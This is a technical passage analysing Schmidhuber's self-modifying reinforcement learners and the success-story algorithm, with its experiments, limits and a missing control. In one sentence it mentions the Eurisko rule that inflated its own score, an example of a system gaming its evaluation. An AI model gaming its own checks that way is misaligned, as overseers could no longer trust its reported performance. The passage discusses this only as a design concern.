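The floor also makes the learner less reliable. In a row of 19 entries, the other 18 must total at least 0.018, so no entry can exceed 0.982. Even with every row at its limit, the learner would produce ten intended instructions of four cells each only 48% of the time. The 1997 learner has fewer instructions to choose from and a limit of 0.994, so at that limit it would produce five intended instructions of four cells each 89% of the time. Schmidhuber accepted this because a learner that always does the same thing no longer explores.

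### One life

The learner's life begins at time 0 and ends at a time $T$ that it need not be given in advance. Its goal is to collect as much reward as possible during that life. When a run ends, only the instruction pointer goes back to its starting position. The work cells keep their contents, the table keeps its probabilities, and the clock keeps running. In the maze, nothing built into the learner marks the end of one trip to the goal and the start of the next.

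Numbers left in the work cells can therefore affect programs that run much later, so Schmidhuber treats the cells as part of the environment. He mentions that Leslie Kaelbling, who co-wrote the 1996 survey, sometimes called this use of the cells "writing on the walls". The stored numbers give the learner a kind of memory but also make an instruction's effects harder to predict. An IncP that raised a useful probability an hour ago may raise a different one now because something has overwritten a work cell.

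A researcher training an ordinary learner can usually test a change by running the same episode with and without it. A learner with one life makes each change in circumstances that may never recur, with no second run for comparison, so it can measure only how quickly reward arrives afterwards. Schmidhuber argued that realistic environments are like this and that exactly repeatable training trials are artificial.

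The 2019 study gives some idea of how much the usual assumptions help. In many experiments with deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks by reward, researchers clear the agent's memory at the start of each episode and end the episode after a set number of steps. Without these aids, a learner in a large maze can wander into a side corridor and go thousands of steps without reward.

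The clock in the 1994 report also counts time spent learning. Schmidhuber found direct measurements of processor time unreliable, so he counted one time step for each operation that goes through a whole row of probabilities, and none for anything else. Drawing an instruction takes one step, and so does drawing each argument, so Add, with three arguments, takes four. IncP takes at least five, because the learner also saves a copy of the old row in case it has to undo the change.

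Under this system, the time a learner spends changing itself lowers its rate of reward, even when the changes do no harm. If it spends half its life adjusting probabilities, it has to earn reward twice as fast in the other half to match the rate it would have had without the adjustments. The 2019 study counted only the time taken by moves in the maze. This made it easier to compare the learner with standard methods, but it also meant that a learner that performs a thousand calculations before each move scores as well as one that performs none.

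### Directed changes and random mutation

The student project that had left Schmidhuber dissatisfied with blind mutation was an early example of genetic programming, the use of a genetic algorithm to evolve programs. He argued that a learner that runs its own instructions can make directed changes, whereas a genetic algorithm makes random ones. The learner could come to alter one cell in a particular way and leave the rest of the table unchanged. He pointed out that crossover had itself evolved because it was useful, and he saw no reason why his learner could not find better search strategies of its own.

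A new learner modifies itself about as blindly as a genetic algorithm. A mutation that picks one of 50 cells at random and gives it one of seven values produces a particular combination once in 350 attempts. The arguments of the learner's first IncProb have a one in 343 chance of specifying a particular cell and value. The learner gains an advantage only if it then changes the rows from which it draws those arguments. If the probability of the right value reaches 0.9 in each of the three rows, IncProb makes the intended change 73% of the time, while the chance for ordinary mutation remains one in 350.

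In 1974 Hans-Paul Schwefel had already described evolutionary methods whose mutation rates adjust themselves during the search, and Schmidhuber and colleagues acknowledged the resemblance. They thought their own system was new in how unevenly it could spread its changes, making many in promising parts of the policy and few elsewhere. The distinction is fair, but it means their system differs from evolutionary methods in degree.

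Genetic programming also has an advantage that the 1994 report does not discuss at length. It can test many programs from the same starting point, and a bad mutation harms only the copy that contains it. The single learner keeps a bad change, and acts on it, until the fixed rule undoes it.

### The price of a larger search space

Schmidhuber conceded that a learner that has to find learning strategies as well as solutions has a larger search space. In the maze, for example, only four of the 21 instructions move the agent, and most of the others take arguments, which require extra time. Counting time as the report does, a new learner attempts a move only about once in 15 time steps. A simpler program that could only step north, south, east or west would attempt one every time step.

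Programmers can reduce this disadvantage from the start by including instructions more complex than Add. An instruction can be a complete learning algorithm, such as one that trains a neural network, and the learner then only has to find out when to use it. Schmidhuber's one general condition was that the language should let programs run about as efficiently as the hardware allows.

The 2019 study added one instruction that runs a neural network on the current inputs and others that alter the network's weights and connections. With basic instructions alone, the learner would need a fairly long sequence just to imitate a single pass through a network, and it would still have to discover how to use the output. With the added instructions, the learner no longer had to invent a way of recognising patterns, but it also had more instructions to choose from at every draw.

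## Deciding which self-modifications to keep: the success-story algorithm

Because a new learner modifies itself almost blindly, most of its early changes are useless or harmful. The success-story algorithm (SSA) finds and undoes them by comparing how fast reward came before and after each change. In 1996 the group in Lugano called the method environment-independent reinforcement acceleration. Schmidhuber and colleagues described its simplest form in 1997. The 1994 version makes the same comparison but at different times.

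### Saving and restoring probabilities

SSA uses a stack, a list in which items are added and removed only at the top. Before an instruction changes a row of the probability table, the learner copies the old row onto the stack. Suppose IncProb raises the same entry twice, first from 0.143 to 0.161 and then to 0.181. The stack now holds the row with 0.143 and, above it, the row with 0.161. Restoring the rows from the top down returns the entry to 0.161 and then to 0.143.

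The stack also holds tags, each of which records a time $t$ and the total reward $R(t)$ the learner had collected by then. Each call of SSA ends by adding a new tag, and the rows saved after that go on top of it. A tag therefore marks the start of a batch of changes, which SSA keeps or undoes as a whole.

Only the table goes back to its earlier state. The work cells keep their contents, the agent stays where it is in the maze, and any other effects of the changed policy remain. Schmidhuber accepted this because nobody can reverse every indirect effect of an action in a realistic environment. But a restored policy may behave differently the second time, since its instructions now work on different numbers.

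### The test

To judge whether a learner is improving, one has to decide how far back to look. A window of a thousand steps is too short if reward arrives every five thousand, and a very long one mixes the current policy's rewards with those of many earlier policies. SSA avoids a fixed window by measuring from the tags still on the stack.

Let $t$ be the current time, $t'$ the time of the top tag and $t''$ the time of the tag below it. If there is only one tag, $t''$ is 0, the start of the learner's life. The top batch passes if

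$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} > \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}$$

A call of SSA goes through these steps:

1. If the stack holds no tag, add the tag $(t, R(t))$ and finish.
2. If the top batch passes the test, add the tag $(t, R(t))$ and finish.
3. If it fails, put back all the rows above the top tag, remove that tag, and return to step 1.

The two periods in the test overlap, because the time since $t''$ includes the time since $t'$, but the test still compares reward rates before and after $t'$. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the rate between $t''$ and $t'$ and the rate since $t'$, so it lies between the two. The left-hand side is the rate since $t'$, so it is larger exactly when reward has come faster since $t'$ than it did between $t''$ and $t'$.

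### An example with three tags

Suppose the stack holds tags at (time 400, reward 20), (700, 50) and (1000, 100). SSA runs at time 1200, when the total reward is 105, and again at time 1500, when it is 108.

| Time of call | Measured from | Reward since then | Steps since then | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1200 | Start of life | 105 | 1200 | 0.0875 |
| 1200 | Tag at 400 | 85 | 800 | 0.106 |
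| 1200 | Tag at 700 | 55 | 500 | 0.110 |
| 1200 | Tag at 1000 | 5 | 200 | 0.025 |
| 1500 | Start of life | 108 | 1500 | 0.072 |
| 1500 | Tag at 400 | 88 | 1100 | 0.080 |
| 1500 | Tag at 700 | 58 | 800 | 0.0725 |
| 1500 | Tag at 1200 | 3 | 300 | 0.010 |

At time 1200, the newest batch fails because 0.025 is less than 0.110. SSA restores the rows that the learner changed after time 1000 and removes the tag. The tag at 700, now on top, passes because 0.110 is more than 0.106, so SSA adds the tag (1200, 105) and the call ends.

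The learner then makes some new changes, which do even worse. At time 1500, SSA undoes them because 0.010 is less than 0.0725. This time it also undoes the batch from 700, because 0.0725 is less than 0.080. It keeps the batch from 400, because 0.080 is more than the 0.072 for the learner's whole life. SSA then adds the tag (1500, 108).

The batch from 700 looked very good at first. Reward rose from 0.100 per step between times 400 and 700 to 0.167 between 700 and 1000. The batch failed later because the 500 steps from 1000 to 1500 brought only 8 reward, and during those steps the learner was also trying out two other batches. SSA measures learning to learn by counting everything that happens after a change, including the results of later changes, because the early change may have led to the later ones. But the numbers would be the same if the batch from 700 had nothing to do with the two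 bad batches that followed it.

Undoing a batch also makes the next test easier. If the tag at 1000 had passed, a new batch would have had to beat the rate since 1000. Once that tag was removed, the slow stretch from 1000 to 1200 counted towards the batch from 700, whose rate dropped from 0.167 to 0.110. Changes made after 1200 therefore had to beat only 0.110.

### Why the whole chain holds

The success-story criterion is a condition on all the tags at once. If the tags that survive a call stand at times $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_k$, just before SSA adds the new one, then

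$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_1)}{t-t_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(t_2)}{t-t_2} < \dots < \frac{R(t)-R(t_k)}{t-t_k}$$

In the example, the chain is 0.0875 < 0.106 < 0.110 after the first call and 0.072 < 0.080 after the second. The later a surviving batch began, the higher the average reward rate since then.

SSA compares only the top two tags, but the whole chain holds because of how the tags were added. SSA added $t_3$, for instance, only after the batch from $t_2$ had passed its test, which means that reward came faster between $t_2$ and $t_3$ than between $t_1$ and $t_2$. Nothing below $t_3$ can have changed since then, because a stack loses entries only from the top. The same holds for every other tag. The surviving tags therefore divide the learner's life into stretches, each with a higher rate of reward than the one before, and the last successful test shows that the stretch since $t_k$ has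 the highest rate of all. Moving the starting point back to an earlier tag adds only stretches with lower rates to the average, which gives the chain of inequalities.

After the first call in the example, the stretches have rates of 0.050, 0.100 and 0.110. After the second call, only two stretches are left, with rates of 0.050 and 0.080.

This argument uses only arithmetic, so it holds in any environment, including a partially observable one. The criterion requires little, since a learner satisfies it if it never changes its policy or if SSA has undone all its changes.

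### When the test takes place

The learner influences when the test happens through the instruction EndSelfMod. A self-modification program is a sequence of instructions, generated by the policy, that changes the policy's probabilities. It begins with the first change after the previous program ends, may include ordinary instructions such as moves in the maze, and ends when the learner draws EndSelfMod.

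In the 1994 version, the rule runs after every instruction, except while a self-modification program is in progress. Each saved row holds the time, the total reward and a pointer to the first row that the same program saved, and there are no separate tags. The comparison is the same, and the period counted towards a program starts with its first change.

The first test therefore comes immediately after EndSelfMod. If no reward has arrived since the program's first change, the reward rate since that change is zero and the algorithm undoes everything the program changed. The changes can survive only if the learner delays EndSelfMod until some reward has arrived. One reason Schmidhuber gave for the instruction was that rewards may be far apart, and nobody can tell the learner in advance how long to wait. His other reason was that two changes may be useful together even though either would do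 harm alone, so the learner must be able to make both before the test.

Waiting counts against the learner because the clock keeps running. It is also hard for a new learner. In the maze, EndSelfMod starts as one of 21 equally likely instructions, so fewer than one program in a hundred is still in progress after a hundred further instructions. The learner can lengthen its programs by making EndSelfMod less likely, but the minimum probability of 0.001 keeps the average wait below about a thousand instructions.

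In the 1994 version, undoing changes also takes time, one time step per row. Suppose a program has earned 30 reward in 290 steps, or 0.103 per step, compared with 0.100 in the stretch before it, so it would pass. If restoring rows that a later program changed takes 20 steps before the check, the rate falls to 30/310, or 0.097, and the earlier program also fails. In principle, this can continue until the stack is empty.

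In the 1997 version, the learner changes itself and tests those changes in separate periods. After EndSelfMod, IncProb has no effect until the learner has received a certain number of nonzero rewards. SSA then runs once, and the learner can change itself again. In the general design, the number of rewards depends on an argument the learner draws with EndSelfMod. Schmidhuber and colleagues fixed it at five in the experiment with seven instructions, so the learner could determine when the trial period began but not how many rewards it covered.

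Schmidhuber (1999), in *A general method for incremental self-improvement and multiagent learning*, uses the term "checkpoints" for the times when SSA runs. SSA does not undo any self-modifications between checkpoints, which leaves time for delayed reward to arrive.

Constant testing catches a bad change early, but it can also remove a good one after a single long gap between rewards, because a change has to pass every test. Waiting for five rewards protects a good change from such gaps, but it also delays the removal of a change that nearly stops reward, since the fifth reward may take a long time to arrive. In most environments, the minimum probabilities should keep this delay from lasting forever, because the learner still occasionally tries other instructions. The lost time then counts against the change when it is tested.

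The 1997 steps as printed also have a small gap. Changes the learner makes before the first call of SSA lie below the first tag, so no later call can undo them. The 1994 version of the rule can undo any change, because it measures each program from its own first change and compares the earliest program with the learner's whole life.

Schmidhuber (2011), in *Lifelong Credit Assignment with the Success-Story Algorithm*, writes that the method "automatically learns to extend self-evaluations until the collected reward statistics are reliable". This is a strong claim, because SSA does not calculate how reliable its statistics are. A learner could acquire the habit of waiting, since changes it tests too early tend to be undone, but in the seven-instruction experiment the programmers had already chosen the number of rewards.

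### The part that the learner cannot change

The 1994 report calls the rule the "unmodifiable top-level credit assignment strategy". None of the learner's instructions can alter the stack, the record of total reward or the comparison. In the experiments, the learner could read the number of stack entries from one of its input cells. Schmidhuber planned to add instructions for examining the entries themselves but had not done so.

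The learner can still affect which changes SSA keeps. It chooses when to draw EndSelfMod, it can earn more reward, and it can repeat a change that SSA has undone. But it cannot lower the standard that SSA applies. If it could, doing so would be the easiest way to keep a change, as with the Eurisko rule that inflated its own score.

This protection limits how far the learner can improve itself. It can find better ways of proposing changes, but it must always evaluate those changes by reward per unit of time, even in an environment where that is a poor guide. Schmidhuber's later Gödel machine instead requires a proof that a change is useful.

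A programmer can also use SSA to decide whether to keep changes made by other learning methods, because it requires only a record of the old settings and the reward received so far. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception*, for example, also applies SSA to changes in the learner's neural network.

### One observation for each change

The most obvious weakness of SSA is that it has only one observation of each change, the average reward since the learner made it. Schmidhuber replied that a learner with a single life has nothing else to go on. In his extreme example, someone is punished tomorrow for having scratched an ear ten years ago. No one can prove that the world doesn't work this way, and a person in such a world would have no chance of discovering the reason for the punishment.

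Schmidhuber and colleagues added that SSA's assumption that a surviving change is useful lasts only until the next call, when SSA checks again with a longer record. Rechecking helps, though less than it may seem. Suppose reward arrives at random with a steady average rate and a change has no effect. Reward is then about as likely to come faster after the change as slower, so the change has a roughly even chance of passing its first test. As the record grows, the reward rate since the change settles to the true average, so the change will eventually fail if the rate before it was above average, but may stay for good if that rate was below average.

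Such changes cannot easily accumulate, because each new one must have a higher reward rate than the last to survive. But the longer record still does not separate the effects of individual changes, because whatever the learner does after its tenth change also counts towards the first nine.

In Schmidhuber's 1994 experiments, the rule hardly ever undid anything older than the ten most recent useful programs. Once the stack had 120 entries, the oldest 100 seemed safe from removal. He took this as support for a plan to save memory by overwriting the oldest entries when the stack was full, after which the rule could no longer undo those changes directly. The stability is weaker evidence that the old changes were good, because the rule can remove an old change only after removing everything above it. It then compares the reward rate since that change with the rate in an early stretch when the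 learner was still earning very little, so almost any early change will pass once performance has improved a lot.

### Changes that survive by luck

An observer with full knowledge of the environment might see that a surviving change is harmful. Schmidhuber thought such a change would usually survive because later, useful changes had more than made up for the damage. He did not consider this a disaster, since the learner still earns reward faster than before and can reverse the harmful change with another self-modification.

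Judging changes in batches can still lose a learner substantial reward. Suppose a learner earns 0.10 reward per step, and one self-modification program makes two changes. One cuts the rate by 20%, and the other raises it by 50%. Together they bring it to 0.12, so the program passes the test and both changes stay. The second change alone would have given 0.15, but SSA cannot remove the first without the second because they belong to the same batch. The learner would have to find the correction itself, and that correction would then have to pass the test.

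### Task changes that look like failures

If the environment changes, a good policy may suddenly earn less, and SSA then undoes self-modifications that were useful for the earlier task. Schmidhuber thought it was misleading to ask what happens when the task changes, because the learner's only task is to collect as much reward as possible. When reward falls, the learner cannot distinguish a new problem set by someone else from a delayed effect of its own earlier actions.

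He expected SSA to undo changes roughly in reverse order until the remaining ones were useful for both tasks. It would undo every change only if nothing from the first task helped with the second. This works well if the learner acquired general skills before specialised ones, because the specialised changes are then at the top of the stack and SSA removes them first. If the learner acquired a general skill last, SSA removes that skill before the specialised ones.

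SSA sometimes undoes changes it should keep. Suppose a learner using the 1994 rule makes two useful changes, at times 1000 and 2000. Its average reward per step is 0.05 before the first change, 0.10 between the two, and 0.15 after the second. At time 3000, the environment starts giving half as much reward for the same behaviour, so the rate drops to 0.075. The learner makes no further changes. By time 5000, its average since the second change has fallen to 0.10, no better than the average between the two changes, so the rule undoes the second change. The learner's reward then drops to 0.05 per step. The second change was still as useful as before, but SSA only compares present reward with past reward and doesn't estimate what the learner would now receive without the change.

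The opposite error is also possible. If the environment starts to give twice as much reward, a useless change that the learner made shortly before will look like a success.

The problem has occurred in practice. In *ssa-bias-transfer-mazes*, a small 2026 reimplementation with a different learner, a strict test tended to empty the stack whenever the goal moved, so the program waits 200 steps before testing a change. Schmidhuber mentioned another remedy in 1994, letting a human teacher prevent the rule from undoing changes the teacher considers valuable. This would work if the teacher is right, but a person would then be deciding which changes to keep, as Lenat did with Eurisko.

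### Greediness

SSA always keeps the policy with the best record so far. It can therefore get stuck, because it rejects any change that makes things worse for a while, even if that change is a necessary step towards something much better. Suppose one change lowers the reward rate from 0.10 to 0.08, and a second, which only helps after the first, would then raise it to 0.15. If SSA measures the drop before the second change, it undoes the first and the learner never benefits from the second.

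Schmidhuber and colleagues accepted that the strategy appears greedy but argued that the learner can adjust how greedy it is, because its own policy affects when SSA runs. A learner that delays EndSelfMod can make both changes before the test, which is an advantage over a fixed schedule. But a habit of waiting is also a policy change, so it survives only if it leads to faster reward under the same test. If a learner has never happened to wait long enough for a pair of changes to pay off, nothing in its reward history favors waiting.

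### When reward only falls

In some environments, reward falls over time whatever the learner does. Suppose each period of a thousand steps yields 10% less reward than the one before. A learner that received 100 in the last period now makes a change that raises its reward by 5%. It receives 94.5 instead of 90, but SSA undoes the change because 94.5 is less than 100. SSA would keep a 20% improvement at first, because the reward would be 108. Two periods later, the average per period since the change would have fallen to about 98, and SSA would undo that change too.

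Schmidhuber and colleagues conceded that SSA makes little sense in such an environment, since the learner can satisfy the criterion only by having no changes on its stack. They pointed out that negative reward alone is not a problem, because a learner that loses reward more slowly than before, such as 0.02 per step instead of 0.05, counts as improving. This allowed them to use SSA in a chasing game in which an agent gains a point when it catches its prey and loses one when it gets caught.

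### What the method does not guarantee

Schmidhuber and colleagues say that no method, including SSA, can guarantee in every environment that a learner will earn more reward in each successive interval or find the best policy. They also promise no particular speed of improvement, and correctly add that Q-learning is not guaranteed to converge in finite time. But Q-learning has been proven to converge in environments that meet certain conditions, while SSA has no such proof even for those environments. The group saw little to gain from using SSA on simple mazes where standard methods already work.

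They do claim that the learner "cannot help getting better" if the environment and the initial instructions allow changes that lead to lasting increases in the rate of reward. Because no probability ever reaches zero, the learner will sooner or later make such changes, and SSA will tend to keep them. But the argument gives no time limit, so a learner with a limited life may never make them.

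## Experiments with self-modifying programs and what they show

In 1994 Schmidhuber tested the learner on two small tasks, writing numbers and finding a way through a maze. He described these case studies as "not designed to impress but to illustrate", and he compared the learner only with a copy that could not change its probabilities. After the move to Lugano, the group gave its learners harder tasks, some with several learners in the same environment.

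### Filling thirty variables

In the writing task, the environment contains 30 variables, numbered 0 to 29, which all start at zero. Every 1,000 time steps, the environment gives the learner one point for each variable whose value equals its own number, then resets them all to zero. A perfect score is 30. Variable 0 is already correct after each reset, so a learner that does nothing scores 1.

Of the 19 instructions, only Write can change a variable. It copies a number from one work cell into the variable that another work cell specifies. If both arguments lead to the same cell and that cell contains 7, Write puts a 7 into variable 7, which is correct. A loop that did this, added 1 to the cell and jumped back could fill all 30 variables in about 210 time steps. But a new learner starts with no information that Write matters or that its two arguments should match.

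Schmidhuber ran the learner for a billion time steps, long enough for a million rewards. This took about half a day on a workstation. When he disabled the instructions IncP and DecP, the mean reward stayed at about 1.4, most of it from variable 0. With both enabled, it rose to 23.7.

| Time steps | Mean reward (out of 30) | Surviving changes | Surviving self-modification programs |
|---|---|---|---|
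| Start | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 million | 10.5 | 66 | 40 |
| 400 million | 19.3 | 131 | 90 |
| 1 billion | 23.7 | 185 | 132 |

The learner made two-fifths of this gain in the first hundredth of its life. It first got all 30 variables right after about 287 million steps, but the minimum probabilities kept it from doing so consistently. Over its life it collected 18.7 million of a possible 30 million points, a maximum that only a learner with the right program from the start could reach.

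### The maze and a misprint

The other task, also run for a billion steps, was Sutton's 9-by-6 maze. With self-modification switched off, a trip to the goal took 12,637 time steps on average, and the shortest took 168. With self-modification, the average fell to 79.7 by the end, and the shortest trip took 22. The learner's best trip was close to the minimum of 14, but its average trip was still nearly six times the minimum.

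Schmidhuber's 1994 report wrongly gives the total reward without self-modification as about 79 million. At 100 per trip, that would require 790,000 trips, or one every 1,266 steps. An average of 12,637 steps per trip allows only 79,000 trips and a total reward of 7.9 million.

The layout of the maze helps to determine which figure is wrong. The goal lies at the end of a dead-end corridor, three moves from its mouth. An agent that picks directions at random needs 540 moves on average to get from the mouth to the goal, because it keeps wandering back out. A learner with unmodified probabilities attempts about one move every 15 time steps, so this last stretch alone would take it about 8,100 time steps. Its reported trip length is therefore plausible, and its reported total is ten times too high. The self-modifying learner earned 957 million, which is about 120 times as much as the other learner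 rather than 12 times.

Schmidhuber also ran the maze experiment with corrupted inputs, for 1.5 billion steps. The shortest trip took 18 steps, slightly fewer than with clean inputs, though the learner also had more time to train. This suggests that the learner did not depend much on what it sensed. Every trip begins on the same field, so a memorised sequence of moves can reach the goal without sensing, and the instruction pointer keeps the learner's place in the sequence. But Schmidhuber gives no average trip length for this run, so the noise may still have made the typical trip longer.

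### Plateaus and bursts

In all three runs, the learner's best result stayed nearly the same for a long time and then improved several times in quick succession.

| Run | Record before the plateau | Length of the plateau | Burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 variables | 21 correct | Nearly 100 million steps | Four new records in under 20 million steps, up to 26 correct |
| Maze | 83 steps | 5.3 million steps | Six new records in about 2.5 million steps, down to 32 |
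| Maze with noisy inputs | 51 steps | 533 million steps, with one improvement to 50 | 13 new records in about 100 million steps, down to 20 |

Schmidhuber compared these bursts to the history of science. In his view, the learner made a "revolutionary" discovery, a large shift of inductive bias, which allowed a series of smaller improvements. He added that when a learner seems stuck, an observer can never rule out further improvement.

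The numbers of surviving changes give this mixed support. During the burst in the noisy maze, the number of surviving self-modification programs rose from 96 to 137, about four times as fast as its average rate until then. In the clean maze, it rose from 17 to 22, no faster than its earlier average. SSA also keeps more changes whenever reward is rising, whatever the cause, so a growing stack is weak evidence of what started the rise.

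Ordinary trial and error can also produce bursts of progress. A loop that fills variables one after another is little use until all its parts are in place, but then each small repair may add another correct variable. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* suggests that the step-wise learning curves in Schmidhuber's later maze experiments may come from the long instruction sequences the learner needs for perception. Neither explanation requires the learner to have become better at learning.

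### Five functions of increasing difficulty

In 1997 Schmidhuber and colleagues gave the simpler machine with seven instructions a sequence of functions to compute:

$$x+y,\quad x+y-z,\quad (x+y-z)^2,\quad (x+y-z)^4,\quad (x+y-z)^8$$

In each trial, the environment puts random numbers into work cells 0, 1 and 2. The trial ends with a reward of 1 when work cell 6 contains the right answer to within 0.0001. At first, every trial uses the first function. Whenever reward speeds up by more than a set amount over two trials, the chance of getting the next function rises by one percentage point, so the tasks become harder only as the learner improves.

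After about 940 million instruction cycles, or 100 million trials, the learner could compute the last function almost perfectly. Its most probable program subtracts $y$ from $z$, subtracts the result from $x$, squares the answer three times and jumps back to the first cell. Multiplying the final probabilities shows that the learner drew exactly these five calculations in about 73% of passes.

The group estimated that random search would need about $10^{17}$ trials to find a solution to the last function, so the learner was about a billion times faster. The estimate is consistent with the number of possible programs, since five instructions of four numbers each, with seven possible values per number, give $7^{20}$, or about $8 \times 10^{16}$, combinations. But the learner, unlike random search, could build on earlier solutions, and it met the functions in a helpful order. From the third function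 on, each is the square of the one before, so its program needs only one extra multiplication. If the earlier instructions are already in place, a random draw produces the right one about once in 2,401 attempts. A fixed method that only made successful instructions more likely could also benefit from such an order, as the group's own program search did on a series of mazes.

The learner changed its probabilities about 500,000 times, and only about 200 of those changes survived. These figures are hard to reconcile with the description of IncProb. The final program depends on 21 entries that rose from 1/7 to between 0.848 and 0.994. At 15 percent per raise, each entry needs at least 25 raises, or more than 500 in total. Either IncProb was stronger than the group described, or one stack entry could cover several raises. The survival rate is therefore approximate, though even 1,000 survivors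 would be just 0.2% of the changes.

### Two agents with keys and doors

In *Simple principles of metalearning*, Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1996) had already put two learners into the same environment, a 600 by 500 pixel area with obstacles. Agent A has to find a key and open a door for agent B. Agent B then has to go through the door, find a second key and open a second door, which clears the way to the goal. The agent that reaches the goal receives a reward of 5, and the other receives 3. Neither agent is rewarded for anything else, including finding a key.

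Each agent can see up to 50 pixels ahead and recognise obstacles, its own key, its own door and the goal. Its instructions include moving forward and turning relative to its key, its door or the goal. These instructions are much more helpful than Add and Mov because a programmer has already decided which objects matter.

At first, the agents reached the goal about once every 300,000 cycles. Schmidhuber and colleagues report that over 130,000 trials, or a billion cycles, the average trial became 60 times shorter, which makes it about 5,000 cycles. The reported result is the mean of only four runs, though the 1994 experiments used single runs. Several variants of Q-learning could not solve the task.

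In a book chapter from the same year, Schmidhuber and colleagues stress that their learners solved a complex task of this kind "solely by self-modifications". The result is good evidence that the method can deal with long-delayed reward and limited sight. The failure of Q-learning is weaker evidence about self-modification, because the two kinds of learner also differ in other ways. For example, the self-modifying agents can use the instruction pointer as memory, which would help in a partially observable environment even if the method of learning were fixed.

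### Agents that hunt each other

Zhao and Schmidhuber studied learners that face other learners in *Incremental Self-Improvement for Life-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1996). In the predator-prey experiment that the 1997 paper describes, each of three agents chases one of the others while avoiding capture. The predator gains a point for each catch, and the prey loses one. Each agent's task gets harder as the others improve.

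The group reports that all three agents' stacks tended to grow as each agent found better ways to chase and escape and its losses became smaller. If the agents receive no other rewards, their three totals always add up to zero, so they cannot all be losing overall or all improve over the same period. All three stacks can still grow because each agent measures its reward from its own checkpoints, and one may be ahead of its earlier record while another has not yet fallen behind its own. An agent's reward also depends on how well the others play, so a rising reward may mean only that they have got worse. Testing each agent against saved copies of earlier opponents would show whether it had improved or its opponents had got worse.

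Zhao and Schmidhuber (1998), in *Solving a complex prisoner's dilemma with self-modifying policies*, applied the approach to a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate. *Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* cites this work as part of the evidence that self-modifying policies are useful with several agents and in partially observable environments.

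### What switching off self-modification tests

Only the instructions IncP and DecP can change the table in the 1994 learner, so disabling them removes all learning and leaves a program that draws its instructions at random for a billion steps. The comparison with such a program shows convincingly that the full learner learned, since a rise in mean reward from 1.4 to 23.7 is not a fluke, even in a single run.

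The rise in mean reward does not show that the learner got better at learning. A simpler learner could pick a cell, a value and an amount at random, make the change, and let SSA undo it if reward does not speed up. Although this learner never changes its method, its mean reward could also rise from 1.4, with plateaus and bursts. Its stack would grow too, and every surviving batch would meet the success-story criterion.

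Blind changes might have been enough for these tasks. The 1994 table has 91 program cells with 19 possible values each, or 1,729 entries. After the early stages, the learner made roughly 4,000 to 6,600 changes per million steps, or at least 4 million over its life. Spread evenly, these would change every entry more than 2,000 times. In the 1997 experiment, IncProb's three arguments allow 343 combinations, so half a million changes would try each one about 1,450 times. These calculations leave out the need for several changes to work together, so they do not prove that blind search would succeed. Still, success alone is weak evidence that the changes were directed.

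### Signs of learning to learn

The best direct evidence comes from changes to the self-modifying instructions themselves. At one point in the 30-variable run, Schmidhuber examined a stack of 167 entries. Five had changed the probability of IncP in cell 14, and eight had changed the probability of EndSelfMod in various cells. (He dates this stack to 80 million steps, but it had only 131 entries at 400 million and 185 at the end, so 800 million seems more likely.) He suggested that such entries may reflect learning how to learn.

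The eight changes to EndSelfMod are about what one would expect by chance, since an even spread of the 167 surviving changes over all 19 values would give it about nine. Five changes to a single entry are harder to dismiss as chance. They show that the learner repeatedly adjusted how often it modified itself at one place in its program, and that SSA kept the adjustments. But many surviving changes were concentrated in a few cells, and IncP will change the same entry repeatedly if its registers keep pointing to the same place. The stack also does not record whether the extra uses of IncP led to better changes.

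In the function experiment, the learner used IncProb to modify itself much more often soon after the start than near the end. Schmidhuber and colleagues interpreted the decline as the learner discovering that there was little left to learn.

A simpler explanation for the decline is that learning to compute the function makes self-modification rare, whether or not there is anything left to learn. The finished program consists of five calculations and a jump back to the first cell. Once those instructions have high probabilities, IncProb has a low probability in the same rows, and the pointer rarely gets past the jump to cells where IncProb is still likely.

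The early rise is better evidence, since computing a sum does not require more uses of IncProb. In the 30-variable run, however, the number of changes fell early on. The learner made 36,729 changes in its first million steps, 9,045 in the second and about 4,000 per million by step 10 million, though the rate rose to 6,600 per million much later. Different tasks may require different amounts of self-modification, but the early drop may also be partly an accident. IncP and DecP work only if a certain work cell contains a number from 1 to 99, and by step 10 million most work cells contained other numbers, some large.

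In the 1997 paper, the group called it "quite difficult" to find out how far the learner used self-modification to learn about self-modification, and offered the frequency plot only to give a vague idea of what was going on.

*Learning to learn with active adaptive perception* looks instead at when the surviving changes were made. In difficult mazes, the learners made a brief burst of useful changes at the start, and later produced more and more changes that survived to the end. The paper presents the later increase as learning to learn. But later changes have faced fewer tests, so more of them would survive even if their quality stayed the same. The paper attributes a sharp peak at the very end to this effect, which could also account for some of the gradual increase before it.

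### A comparison with a fixed learning method

The 2019 study also compared the plain self-modifying learner with a deep recurrent Q-network, a strong fixed method. This method replaces the Q-table with a neural network that has memory, and trains it repeatedly on stored experiences. The learners were tested in ten easy and ten difficult mazes on a 13-by-13 grid, with 5 million moves in each easy maze and 80 million in each difficult one.

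By the end, the self-modifying learner earned reward at about 30% of the best possible rate in the easy mazes, compared with about 70% for the network. In the difficult mazes, it reached about 2% and the network about 40%. The self-modifying learner found useful changes early and then hardly improved, even though learning to learn should help most over a long life in a hard environment.

The network took 40 to 50 days of computing time on a difficult maze, while most of the self-modifying learners took 20 to 60 hours. It also got stuck in some mazes. When a self-modifying policy controlled when the network was used and trained, the combination did about as well as the network alone in the difficult mazes. It got stuck significantly less often when each trip began at a random place.

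This result is useful for choosing a method, but it does not settle whether the self-modifying learner had improved its own learning. The network started with a much better way of recognising situations and reusing past experience. A learner could greatly improve its learning method and still do worse than one using a good method that someone else designed.

### The missing control

A proper control would differ from the original learner only in proposing changes by a fixed method. It would keep the same instructions, table, minimum probabilities and success-story algorithm, but IncP, DecP and EndSelfMod would have no effect when drawn. Instead, a separate process would choose a cell, a value and an amount at random throughout the run, with the same frequency and delay before testing as in a new learner. Each change would take as much time as in the original. Both versions could learn to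 fill variables or reach a goal, but only the original could learn to make better changes.

Neither the 1994 report nor the 1997 journal paper includes this control, and none of the five learners in the 2019 study provides it. Schmidhuber described the method in 2011 as "waiting to be re-discovered", but added no new experiments. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle, since the 1994 runs took about half a day each on the workstations of the time. A researcher would need to run each version many times, because a burst that comes after 900 million steps in one run might come much earlier or later in another.

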